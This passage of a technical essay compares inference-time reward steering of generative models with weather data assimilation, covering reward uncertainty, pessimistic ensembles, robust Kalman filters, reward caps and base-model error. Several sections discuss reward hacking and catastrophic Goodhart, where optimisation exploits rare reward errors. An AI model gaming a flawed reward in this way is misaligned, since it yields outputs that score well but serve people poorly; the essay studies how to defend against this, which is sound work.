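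exp(−(x − â)²/2(R + s²)).

This is additive inflation of R. It changes the reward strength from λ to λ/(1 + 2λs²). Reward damping uses the same formula, but there s² is the uncertainty about the finished sample.

The formula limits steering because the damped value stays below 1/(2s²) however large λ is. With P = 4 and s² = 3, the gain therefore stays below 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who keeps raising λ because the outputs look better can't push them further than the knowledge of the peak justifies.

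Averaging the likelihood rather than the reward matters. Averaging the reward −(x − a)² would give −(x − â)² − s². The −s² term is the same for every output, so it cancels, and the sampler steers as hard as it would if the peak were known exactly.

### Uncertainty about each output's score

A typical learned reward has no known peak, but it may have an estimated error for each output. Suppose an output's score is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(λr) is then exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), which is what a certain reward of

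μ + λσ²/2

would give. Uncertain outputs get a bonus. If text A has a certain score of 2 and text B a score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, then at λ = 1 text B counts as 2.63 and comes out ahead. Steering in this way seeks out the texts that the reward model understands least.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this bonus and also an opposite rule. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of the score by a worse one, but pays 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice multiplies the believed distribution by exp(−λr), which favors low scores. The effective reward is then

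−(1/λ) × log of the average of exp(−λr),

which for a Gaussian score equals μ − λσ²/2. Text B now counts as 0.38, and text A wins easily.

A third rule comes from trading off average reward against divergence, which also leads to the tilted distribution. This trade-off is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the possible scores leaves only μ, with no bonus or penalty. It gives the same distribution as Bayes' rule when the reward is certain, but a different one when the reward is uncertain. The bonus comes from an invented event, "optimal", whose probability grows exponentially with the score, and that is a weak reason to prefer text B. The best argument for the penalty is that steering selects high scores, and those with large errors are the most likely to be too high.

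Applying all three rules to an uncertain peak gives a surprising result that follows from the formulas of Hahami and colleagues but is not one of their findings.

| Rule | Effective reward, uncertain score | Effective R, uncertain peak |
|---|---|---|
| Average the reward | μ | R |
| Average the likelihood | μ + λσ²/2 | R + s² |
| Pessimistic rule | μ − λσ²/2 | R − s², if s² is below R |

When the location of the reward's peak is uncertain, pessimism is no substitute for a larger R, because it makes the sampler steer harder. Outputs far from â have the most uncertain scores, so the pessimistic rule penalizes them most and keeps the sampler closer to â. The bonus offsets part of the low score of distant outputs, which is how averaging the likelihood weakens the pull toward â. If the reward is evidence about one desired output, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the true temperature,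 R + s² is the correct choice.

The pessimistic penalty also has no effect if every score is equally uncertain, because it is then the same for all outputs and cancels. Shrinking the scores corrects for equal uncertainty by keeping only the fraction of each score's distance from the average that is real, as in the earlier best-of-n calculation. When σ² is the same for every output, applying this fraction is the same as lowering λ. When σ² varies, shrinkage moves each uncertain score towards the average, so it lowers high scores and raises low ones, whereas the pessimistic penalty lowers both.

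*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) proposes a related rule for fine-tuning. It divides each output's score by the variance of that score, so each output has its own reward strength. In a simulated choice among three options, the option with the lowest true reward had the least reliable estimate. Optimising the estimates alone gave a worse result than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 trials. Taking the variances into account reduced that rate to 0.15%.

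Their formula for the best distribution needs a correction. If two outputs have scores of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1, dividing each score by its variance gives 0.5 and 1, which favours the second output. Subtracting 10 from both scores first should change nothing, but the division then gives −2 and −9, which strongly favours the first. Solving their optimisation problem again shows that a constant must be subtracted from every score before dividing, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With this correction, shifting all the scores by the same amount no longer changes the distribution.

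### Reward ensembles and shared errors

The usual way to estimate σ² is to train several reward models and compare their scores. In 2024, Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the pessimistic rule. As λ approaches zero, the adversary's changes shrink to nothing and the rule gives the mean. As λ grows without limit, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the rule gives the minimum. For Gaussian scores, the rule gives exactly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance.

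Suppose eight of ten reward models give a text a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| λ | Pessimistic rule | Mean minus λ/2 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At λ = 5, the variance formula gives a value far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default because a small ensemble gives little information about the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They also note that the strength of the pessimism could have its own coefficient instead of being set by λ.

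None of these rules can correct errors that the models share. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Such differences show how much chance in training affects a score, but not whether the preference data has errors, because all ten models learned from it.

Suppose k models each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation η. The error variance of their mean is η + (1 − η)/k, but the expected variance among their scores is only 1 − η. With ten models and η = 0.9, these are 0.91 and 0.1, so the models' disagreement greatly understates the error in their mean. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members'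 errors were correlated.

Wang and colleagues give a similar formula for the benefit of adding models. In their example, there are two possible answers, and each model's evidence for the correct one has mean 1 and variance 1, so a single model is right 84% of the time. Four models with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right 90% of the time, and adding more models can't raise this above 92%.

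### A case where pessimism cannot choose

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies pessimism in its strictest form. Each answer is either good or bad, and a learner sees some prompts with labelled answers. It must then pick a good answer to a new prompt from several that the base model proposes. Strict pessimism accepts an answer only if it is good under every reward function that fits the data and labels at least one of the proposed answers good.

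In one of their examples, this works perfectly. The possible answers to each prompt are numbered, and all answers up to some unknown cutoff are good. If at least one proposed answer is good, the lowest-numbered one must be good, and the pessimistic learner picks it without learning the cutoff. Learning a good-or-bad reward function from the data and then optimising it fails here, because the data contain no information about the cutoff for a new prompt.

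In the counterexample, every prompt has two possible answers, A and B. For all prompts but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. For the exceptional prompt, the roles are swapped. The learner doesn't know which prompt is exceptional, so when a new prompt arrives, only A is good under some reward functions that fit the data, and only B is good under others. Neither answer is good under all of them, so the pessimistic learner rejects both.

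Yet the problem is easy, because choosing A except where the data have shown that A is bad goes wrong on at most one prompt. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can solve every solvable problem of this kind by learning to compare pairs of answers and choosing the one that wins the most comparisons. Strict pessimism fails because it lets an unlikely possibility rule out an answer as easily as a likely one. The rule of Hahami and colleagues weights possibilities by their probability, so at a moderate λ it would still prefer A.

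### Avoiding bad outputs under a given reward

A sampler can also be cautious about its outputs while trusting its reward. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer diffusion models to improve their worst results. They define the cost of an output as minus its reward and measure risk by the conditional value-at-risk, which at a level of 80% is the average cost of the worst fifth of outputs. Reducing it is equivalent to ordinary steering with an adjusted cost,

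t + max(cost − t, 0)/(1 − 0.8),

where t is a threshold that the method finds by a numerical search. Costs below t make no difference, and the excess above t counts five times. An existing sampler can therefore use the adjusted cost without any change to the base model. The method also allows a mixture of this measure and the average cost.

Liang and Yu compared the ordinary and risk-averse versions of SVDD, a resampling method. The first test used artificial data with many extreme values. The second used pictures of cats from Stable Diffusion v1.5, with a reward for images that compress into small files. Lower is better for all the numbers in the table.

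| Measure | Base model | Ordinary steering | Risk-averse steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, average | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Artificial data, worst fifth | 8.38 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Cat pictures, average | 96.0 | 73.0 | 67.1 |
| Cat pictures, worst fifth | 123.4 | 89.7 | 78.4 |

With a reward for predicted beauty, the gains were much smaller: the average score of the worst fifth rose from 5.52 to 5.53.

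The average cost also improved, which the method doesn't guarantee. Part of the reason may be that counting the excess five times is like using a λ five times as large for outputs beyond the threshold. But stronger steering probably isn't the whole explanation, because on the artificial data the risk-averse version had lower extreme costs at a given likelihood under the base model, at all four reward strengths that Liang and Yu tried.

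The method does not check whether the reward is right. It treats the lowest-scoring outputs as the worst, so it misses bad pictures that the reward overrates. But costs below t make no difference, so the pure form of the method gives no extra weight to scores beyond the threshold, whether they are deserved or mistaken.

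## What protects against rare, very large reward errors?

A reward that is almost always right can still ruin a sampler's output. In an earlier example, a 20-point error on one output in a million gave that output 99.8% of the tilted distribution. Lowering λ would reduce the effect of the error, but it would also weaken every correct score. Weather centres face the same problem with broken instruments, and handle it by making a reading's weight depend on how far it is from the forecast.

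### Rejecting readings and limiting their pull

In the Kalman update, the gain doesn't depend on the reading. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, traces this to the assumption that errors are Gaussian. The penalty for differing from a reading, (y − x)²/2R, has a slope proportional to the distance, so a reading twice as far away moves the estimate twice as far. In the thermometer example (P = 4, R = 1), the reading of 35 °C moved the estimate from 19 °C to 31.8 °C. If a misplaced decimal point had turned a reading of 10.0 °C into 100 °C, the estimate would have moved to 83.8 °C.

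The simplest defence is to reject a reading when

(y − m)² > α²(P + R).

ECMWF long used an α of about 5, which in this example rejects any reading more than 11.2 °C from the forecast. The rule fails when the forecast itself is wrong. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) describes the storm Martin, which reached France on 27 December 1999. ECMWF's reanalysis rejected most pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, and placed the storm too far east. A manual check showed that all the French readings were correct.

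Readings that passed this test faced a second one, which treated a small share of them as gross errors with no information about the weather. Its weights dropped sharply from full to almost nothing. When Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of innovations, they found few errors of that kind. One exception came from Chinese aircraft, which for three months in 2007 reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign. Most other outliers carried some information, and their frequencies fitted a Huber distribution, which is Gaussian in the middle and exponential in the tails. The matching penalty is

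(y − x)²/2R if |y − x| is at most c, and (2c|y − x| − c²)/2R beyond that.

Past c the penalty is a straight line, so the reading's pull on the estimate stops growing. With c = 1 °C, every reading above 24 °C gives the same most probable temperature, 23 °C.

ECMWF adopted this penalty in September 2009 for balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and land stations, and widened the rejection limit to about 15 standard deviations. With the penalty, every station kept at least 16% of its normal weight in the analysis of Martin, and the storm's centre moved west to match the readings. The gain was smaller for Lothar, which had struck a day earlier. Its analysed minimum pressure fell only from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa, compared with an observed minimum of 962.4 hPa, partly because the model's grid was too coarse. Over three months of 2008, the change slightly improved forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere and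 made no difference in the Southern.

Even when the pull of each reading is limited, outliers that agree with each other can still overrule the forecast (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010, *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*). In the example, three thermometers that all read 35 °C would raise the estimate to 31 °C, and four would raise it to 34.1 °C. This is sensible if their errors are independent. But during testing, one isolated Antarctic station reported every hour with a constant error of 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. Each reading had a small weight, but because they all repeated the same error, together they pulled the forecast about 8 hPa towards the false value within a few cycles.

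### Generalised Bayes

Generalised Bayes replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss ℓ(x) that the user chooses:

new belief ∝ prior × exp(−ℓ(x)).

The tilted distribution already has this form, with −λ × reward as the loss. The form is useful in filtering because the loss doesn't have to describe the instrument's errors, so a user can pick one that limits the influence of any single reading.

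Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, multiply the log-likelihood by a weight W² that shrinks as the reading moves away from the forecast. One of their choices is

W² = 1/(1 + (y − m)²/(c²R)).

This amounts to tempering with a power that depends on the reading, and it replaces R with R/W². A bad reading's influence is measured as the divergence between the beliefs with and without it. This influence is unbounded for the ordinary Kalman filter, but bounded for the modified filter if W and W² × |y| stay bounded. The modified update is as fast as the ordinary one, whereas two older robust filters took up to 3.7 and 5.3 times as long in the paper's tracking tests.

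Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, derive their loss from score matching, which compares the slopes of log-probabilities instead of their values. For a Gaussian likelihood the loss is still quadratic in x, so the result is a Kalman update with altered inputs. In one dimension, let d² be the squared standardised innovation, (y − m)²/(P + R). Then

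k² = 1/(1 + d²/q²)

R becomes R/(2k²)

y − m becomes (y − m) × (1 + 2k²R/(q²(P + R))).

The threshold q² defaults to the number of readings in the update, which is 1 here. The reading of 35 °C has an innovation of 16 and a d² of 51.2, which makes k² about 0.019. R rises from 1 to 26.1 and the gain falls from 0.80 to 0.13. The adjusted innovation is 16.1, so the estimate is 21.1 °C. Its variance is 3.5, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary filter, so the filter no longer reports low uncertainty after a surprising reading.

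The table compares the estimates in °C, with c = 1 for the Huber penalty and the weighted likelihood.

| Reading | Kalman | Reject beyond 5 standard deviations | Huber | Weighted likelihood | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 21.0 |
| 25 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.0 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| 35 | 31.8 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 83.8 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 19.5 |

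Under the last two methods, a reading has less influence the more implausible it is. But as the first row shows, the weighted likelihood gives too little weight to a good reading, and score matching gives it too much. Score matching can even overshoot the reading, as when a reading of 20 °C produces an estimate of 20.2 °C. Reimann and Reich acknowledge that their default is overconfident when there are few readings. It overstates the information in a single good reading by 31% on average, but by no more than 1/N when an update uses N readings.

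### Robustness against stability in the Lorenz models

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested their filter on a Lorenz-96 system with 100 variables, where each reading had a one in a thousand chance of being replaced by the number 100. One version was about as accurate as an ensemble filter with Huber's penalty, but its accuracy depended less on the choice of threshold.

Reimann and Reich used a harsher test, in which up to a quarter of the readings had errors whose typical size was up to 27.5 times the assumed one. In a 40-variable Lorenz-96 system with ten ensemble members, the ordinary filter was the most accurate when the readings were clean, and its 90% intervals contained the truth 92% of the time. Across all contamination levels, the ordinary filter's median coverage was 12%. The score-matching filter's coverage stayed between 90% and 92%. The weighted-likelihood filter's coverage stayed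 between 97% and 98%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

They also tried Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables, observing only one. Score matching again did better than the weighted likelihood on contaminated data. Their explanation is that a chaotic forecast needs constant correction, and a filter that only discounts readings may correct it too slowly. Score matching compensates by giving more weight to readings that agree with the forecast. They add that increasing the overall weight of the weighted likelihood would probably narrow the difference.

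They prove that the average variance of their filter stays bounded if the average squared innovation does. But a filter that has lost track of the true state has large innovations, so for strongly nonlinear systems this condition assumes much of what needs to be proved. They conclude that rejecting readings outright suits only systems with plenty of reliable ones.

Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, object that methods of this kind cannot correct a systematic error, because a filter that treats every reading as an outlier ignores them all. In their Lorenz-96 test, the forcing switched between two patterns, and the filters had no information about the switching. Two filters that reject outliers did worse than one with no protection, because they kept rejecting correct readings that contradicted a wrong forecast.

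Their alternative changes how the filter measures the fit between a belief and a reading. Bayes' rule, written as an optimisation, averages −log p(y | x) over the states in the belief. The new filter averages p(y | x) first and then takes −log, so a belief can fit well by staying spread out. After the 35 °C reading, their formulas move the estimate to 21.0 °C and raise the variance from 4 to about 27. A second reading of 35 °C moves the estimate to about 26 °C, compared with 23 °C for score matching. In a tracking test, the weighted likelihood was more accurate when only the readings had outliers, and the new filter was preferable when the motion model was wrong. The new filter needs later readings to determine whether the first was a fault, and a steered sampler doesn't receive any.

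### When a small divergence buys a large false score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether keeping a model close to its base model protects it from large reward errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. The answer depends on whether the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward is too.

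Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 100 then occur in one output in a million. Raising their share to one in a hundred adds about 1.5 to the average score, at a divergence of only 0.08. Raising the share of errors above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand also adds about 1.5, at a divergence of 0.002. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, so almost all of the gain in score comes from error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

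When the error is light-tailed, the trick requires much more divergence than ordinary tilting. If the error is Gaussian with variance 1, making one in ten errors exceed 10 adds about 1 to the score at a divergence of 5. Ordinary tilting adds the same amount at a divergence of 0.5.

The theorem shows that bad distributions exist, but not that optimisation finds them. Selecting outputs by score does find them if the error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail. In that case, as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it returns to the base model's average. If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound.

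For the tilted distribution, the second result follows from independence. The weight exp(λ(V + X)) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX), so the error has no effect on how the true values are distributed. The argument requires exp(λX) to have a finite average at every λ. The corresponding theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes only light tails, which is slightly too weak. If the error's tail falls like exp(−x), the tilted distribution no longer exists once λ reaches 1.

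Light tails are no protection if the error depends on the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is Gaussian with variance 1, and the error X is Gaussian with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected outputs tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because outputs near the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but with either limit, stronger selection can't keep raising the average. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation.

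To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial texts found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13. The tests measured the scores, not the errors in them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

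### Capped and saturating rewards

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The cap has to apply to each output's score, because if only the average is capped, rare, enormous scores can still raise it to the ceiling with almost no divergence.

Capping the reward limits the damage in the one-in-a-million example. With a ceiling 5 points above the common score and λ = 1, the faulty output's weight rises by a factor of e⁵, or 148, instead of 485 million, and its probability is 0.015%. Raising λ to restore the capped reward's effect removes this protection. At λ = 5 the factor is e²⁵, and the faulty output again gets almost all the probability. For an error that affects a fraction f of outputs, λ times the ceiling's height above the common score must stay well below log(1/f), which is 13.8 in this example.

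*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this on a model with only five outputs, where the proxy never errs by more than 0.9. One proxy overrated two rare, bad outputs. As the optimisation strength λ increased, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at λ = 20, where an error of 0.9 multiplies a weight by 66 million. A method that could shift the probabilities in only one direction, and only so far, protected against these errors and ended at 0.60. It did not protect against the errors of a second proxy, which overrated an output that was already common, and the true reward was only about 0.04.

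The larger experiments concern fine-tuning rather than steering. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the language model Gemma2-2B against a learned reward. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. Their preferred method passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1:

new reward = sigmoid(score − score of a reference answer).

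For the usual kind of reward model, this is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer over the reference. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the model before this training, judged by another language model and corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
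| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose as the scores inflated. The sigmoid may not help steering as much as it helped training, because part of its benefit came from stabilizing the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training, and a steered sampler has no critic. The benefit was smaller under a training method without one.

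### Unusual outputs and faulty scores

Huber's penalty limits how strongly a reading can count against a state, whereas a cap on the reward limits how strongly a score can count in favour of an output. Both assume that an extreme value is more likely to be wrong than right. This is often true for an instrument, because the forecast is good and the weather is usually near it. The assumption is less safe for steering, because people steer a model to get outputs that it seldom produces. In the temperature example, the score-matching rule returns 21.1 °C even if the reward correctly peaks at 35 °C.

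The scores alone are not enough to determine whether rare, very large deviations come from the error or the true value. Suppose the true value and the error each have variance 1, except that in one output in a thousand, one of them has variance 100. The scores have exactly the same distribution whether the error or the true value has the larger variance, but the expected true value at a given score differs.

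| Score | Expected true value, rare large errors | Expected true value, rare exceptional outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 7.9 |

A sampler should avoid outputs that score 8 in the first case and favor them in the second. A cap at 4 is a reasonable compromise, but in the second case it loses most of the benefit of finding exceptional outputs. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about an agent that trades stocks. Its real profits are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give it no reason to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

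This also limits methods that adapt to the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one called Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the reward's tail is and uses that estimate to set how pessimistic the selection is. Best-of-Tails would treat both cases in the example alike.

Weather centres use other instruments to judge whether an extreme reading is real or an error. The French readings of storm Martin were credible because neighbouring stations agreed with one another. In steering, trusted people or an independent evaluator can similarly check the highest-scoring outputs. A developer could cap the reward at the highest score these checks still confirm, and raise the cap as they confirm higher scores.

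## What if the base model is wrong as well?

Capping a reward or checking its highest scores corrects only the reward. Weather centres also have to allow for errors in the forecasting model, because every model simplifies the atmosphere, for example by using approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a grid cell. In steering, the base model also has errors, and a strong reward can make them worse by pushing the sampler into states that were rare or absent in the training data.

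### How weather centres represent model error

One method adds random forcing during the forecast. A scheme that ECMWF used for many years multiplies the combined effect of processes such as convection and turbulence by a random factor. This factor varies smoothly in space and time and differs between ensemble members, so the members drift apart as they would if each used a slightly different model. Another method, additive inflation, adds noise drawn from past forecast errors to the finished forecast. Both methods increase the forecast error variance P but don't remove bias.

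Weak-constraint 4D-Var estimates the model's error along with the state. Ordinary 4D-Var looks for a trajectory that obeys the model exactly. The weak-constraint version allows departures from the model but penalizes them. In one dimension, suppose the last analysis was a, with error variance A, and the model predicts no change before the next reading y. Write x₀ for the true starting temperature and η for the model's error, with assumed variance Q. The method minimizes

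(x₀ − a)²/2A + η²/2Q + (y − x₀ − η)²/2R.

The solution divides the innovation among the starting state, the model and the instrument in proportion to A, Q and R. In the thermometer example, the forecast variance of 4 might consist of A = 2 and Q = 2. The innovation of 2 °C then splits into 0.8 °C for the starting state, 0.8 °C for the model and 0.4 °C for the thermometer. The new estimate is still 19 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 20.6 °C. But the centre now also has an estimate of the model's error, which it can carry into the next cycle.

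### Why model error and instrument error are hard to separate

The assumed variances alone determine this split, because a single innovation contains no information about it. If the thermometer always reads 2 °C too high, a weak-constraint system that carries η forward will gradually attribute part of that bias to the model. Variational bias correction can make the opposite mistake and attribute a model's bias to the instrument. A centre that runs both methods can explain the same innovations as model bias or as instrument bias.

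Comparing forecasts of different lengths helps somewhat, because a model's error usually grows during the forecast and an instrument's bias does not. Suppose the innovations average 1.0 °C after 6 hours, 1.5 °C after 12 and 2.0 °C after 18. The model appears to cool by 0.5 °C every 6 hours. Extrapolating back to zero hours leaves 0.5 °C that the model's drift cannot explain. Either the instrument reads 0.5 °C too high or the analysis starts 0.5 °C too cold, and we need an anchor observation to tell which.

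Model errors and errors in the starting state can also differ in spatial pattern. ECMWF uses weak-constraint 4D-Var in the stratosphere, where the model errors are broad and change slowly, while the errors in the starting state are mostly smaller in scale. Near the ground the two kinds look more alike, so the method is harder to use there.

### Biases in the base model and the reward

The formula for the centre of the steered distribution shows how the two errors combine. If the base model's mean is too high by b_m and the reward's peak is too high by b, the steered mean is too high by

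(1 − K)b_m + Kb.

Suppose the base model is 2 °C too warm. With an unbiased reward and a gain K of 0.8, steering reduces the error to 0.4 °C. If the reward is 2 °C too cold, a gain of 0.5 cancels the errors exactly, and a gain of 0.8 leaves the samples 1.2 °C too cold. If the reward is also 2 °C too warm, the samples are 2 °C too warm at every reward strength, and comparing the base model with the reward doesn't reveal the error because they agree. Language models and their reward models could easily share errors in this way, because developers often build the reward model from a similar language model.

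Steering has an advantage over forecasting here because a developer can test the base model alone. A weather forecast already contains the effects of earlier readings, so a forecasting centre cannot easily see what its model would do without them. A developer can set λ to zero and ask trusted people to judge the outputs, and any bias they find belongs to the base model. Having them judge steered outputs as well then gives an estimate of the reward's bias, provided that the base model works as well under steering as without it.

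### Strong rewards and unfamiliar inputs

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for an image generator, that condition fails when the reward is strong enough. The paper's method is well suited to testing the base model because it avoids the biased guidance estimators that most steering uses. It works for rewards that are linear or quadratic in an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes an image's content. For these rewards, changing only the denoiser's input gives exact guidance.

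In the thermometer example, suppose the noisy value during sampling is 18 °C, with noise variance 1, and the reward peaks at 21 °C with R = 1. Together they are equivalent to a single noisy value of 19.5 °C with noise variance 0.5. If the sampler gives the unchanged denoiser this value, the denoiser returns 19.4 °C, which is the correct estimate from the base model, the noisy value and the reward. With a perfect denoiser and small enough steps, the method would draw from the tilted distribution. But a trained network is accurate only near the inputs it was trained on, and a strong reward shifts the input far from them.

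Karczewski and colleagues steered their model towards a higher aesthetic score, which is a linear function of the embedding. They divided the score by its standard deviation, so at λ = 1 each standard deviation multiplies an image's weight by e. They measured realism as the share of generated images that resemble at least one real image of the same class. Held-out real images scored 0.87. The table also gives the score from NIMA, a second aesthetic predictor that was not used in the steering.

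| Method | Aesthetic score | NIMA score | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.38 | 0.62 |
| Shifted inputs, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 5.09 | 0.59 |
| Shifted inputs, λ = 12 | 5.81 | 5.64 | 0.51 |
| Resampling, 16 particles, λ = 10 | 5.79 | 5.30 | 0.58 |

They estimated the tilted distribution by reweighting 1,024 unsteered images from each of 24 classes. The steered images matched this estimate in both aesthetic score and realism up to λ = 3.5. At that strength, the effective sample size of the reweighted images had fallen to 18 per class, so they did not estimate the target for stronger rewards.

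The loss of realism beyond λ = 3.5 has two possible causes. The tilted distribution itself may contain less realistic images because the reward is wrong, or the denoiser may have failed. Several results suggest that the denoiser failed. The model generates an embedding with each image, and the two should agree. Their similarity was 0.82 without steering and 0.81 at λ = 3.5, but only 0.72 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the generated embeddings scored about nine standard deviations above the average for their class, a level that a Gaussian score would exceed about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Resampling, which never changes the denoiser's inputs, kept the similarity at 0.84. It also reached almost the same aesthetic score as the shifted inputs at λ = 12, with clearly better realism, so images with such scores need not be so unrealistic. These results are strong evidence but not proof, because resampling with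 16 particles does not reproduce the tilted distribution either.

Another result shows the denoiser's error without anyone having to judge the images. All the embeddings have the same length, so adding a penalty on their squared length to the reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. The penalty does change the denoiser's inputs, and Karczewski and colleagues found that different penalties could give very different images. A perfect denoiser would have produced the same distribution each time. Developers could use pairs of equivalent inputs to find the reward strength at which a base model stops being reliable.

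The reward may also be unreliable for such images. NIMA and a third predictor also gave the strongly steered images higher beauty scores, but all three were trained on ratings of the same collection of photographs, so they may share errors. The experiment does not show whether people would prefer the images at λ = 12.

Repeating each denoising step is a partial remedy. The sampler adds noise back after a step and denoises again, which lets the base model correct the image again. Doing each step twice raised the realism of unsteered images from 0.62 to 0.71 and that of steered images by a similar amount. It also doubled the computation and made the unsteered images less varied.

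### Measuring the two errors separately

Karczewski and colleagues could measure the errors of the base model and the reward separately because they used a language model that generates molecules as text, which gives the exact probability of each output. They trained it to take noisy embeddings of molecules as an extra input, which they then used to steer it towards chosen chemical properties. The reward was a linear prediction of each property from the embedding.

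To measure the reward's error, let r be the actual property and r̂ the predicted one. If they are jointly Gaussian over the base model's outputs, the divergence between the distributions tilted by r̂ and by r is

λ² × Var(r − r̂)/2.

The divergence left by the reward's error grows with the square of the reward strength. Its share of the unsteered divergence is 1 − R², where R² is the fraction of the property's variance that the prediction explains. For three properties, R² was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the reward's error left 20% to 25% of the unsteered divergence.

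The generator's own error was larger. With steering, its output still diverged from the distribution tilted by the predicted property by 51% to 56% as much as it did without steering. At low reward strengths, the predicted property moved only about half as far as it should have. The steering inputs were no larger than those in training, but they pointed in directions unlike those of any training molecule. A faulty base model can therefore make steering too weak as well as too strong.

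The estimate for the reward assumes that the predictor is as accurate for extreme molecules as for ordinary ones, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Except when steering was weak, best-of-n changed the predicted property by the same amount while diverging less from the base model. It needed a median of 8 samples to match steering at a strength of 2, and 58 at a strength of 5. Best-of-n also never gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

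### Which prior does a diffusion-based weather system use?

Researchers have also built systems that use weather readings to steer a diffusion model. They provide a more direct test of steering with an imperfect base model, because researchers can compare the result with a known state or other readings.

The base model in such a system usually learns from a long record of past weather, so it represents the climate. Hodyss and Morzfeld show that steering it with the latest readings gives the correct posterior given the climate and those readings, but not a forecast from the day before. An ensemble filter uses its latest forecast as the prior, which is much narrower than the climate.

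They show the difference on a simple system of 100 variables that each fluctuate randomly around zero with a long-run variance of about 1. With readings taken every 0.1 time units, each with an error variance of 1, their formulas give an error variance of 0.51 for the diffusion model with the fixed prior and 0.24 for the filter.

A diffusion model can match the filter only if the centre retrains it in every cycle, because its prior comes from its training set. The centre would draw many states from the latest posterior, run each one forward to the time of the next readings, and train a new diffusion model on the results. Hodyss and Morzfeld consider this computationally demanding. A model that keeps the fixed prior but takes a single forecast as an additional input needs less computation, and its accuracy falls between that of the fixed-prior model without the forecast and that of the retrained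 model.

### Using the forecast without retraining

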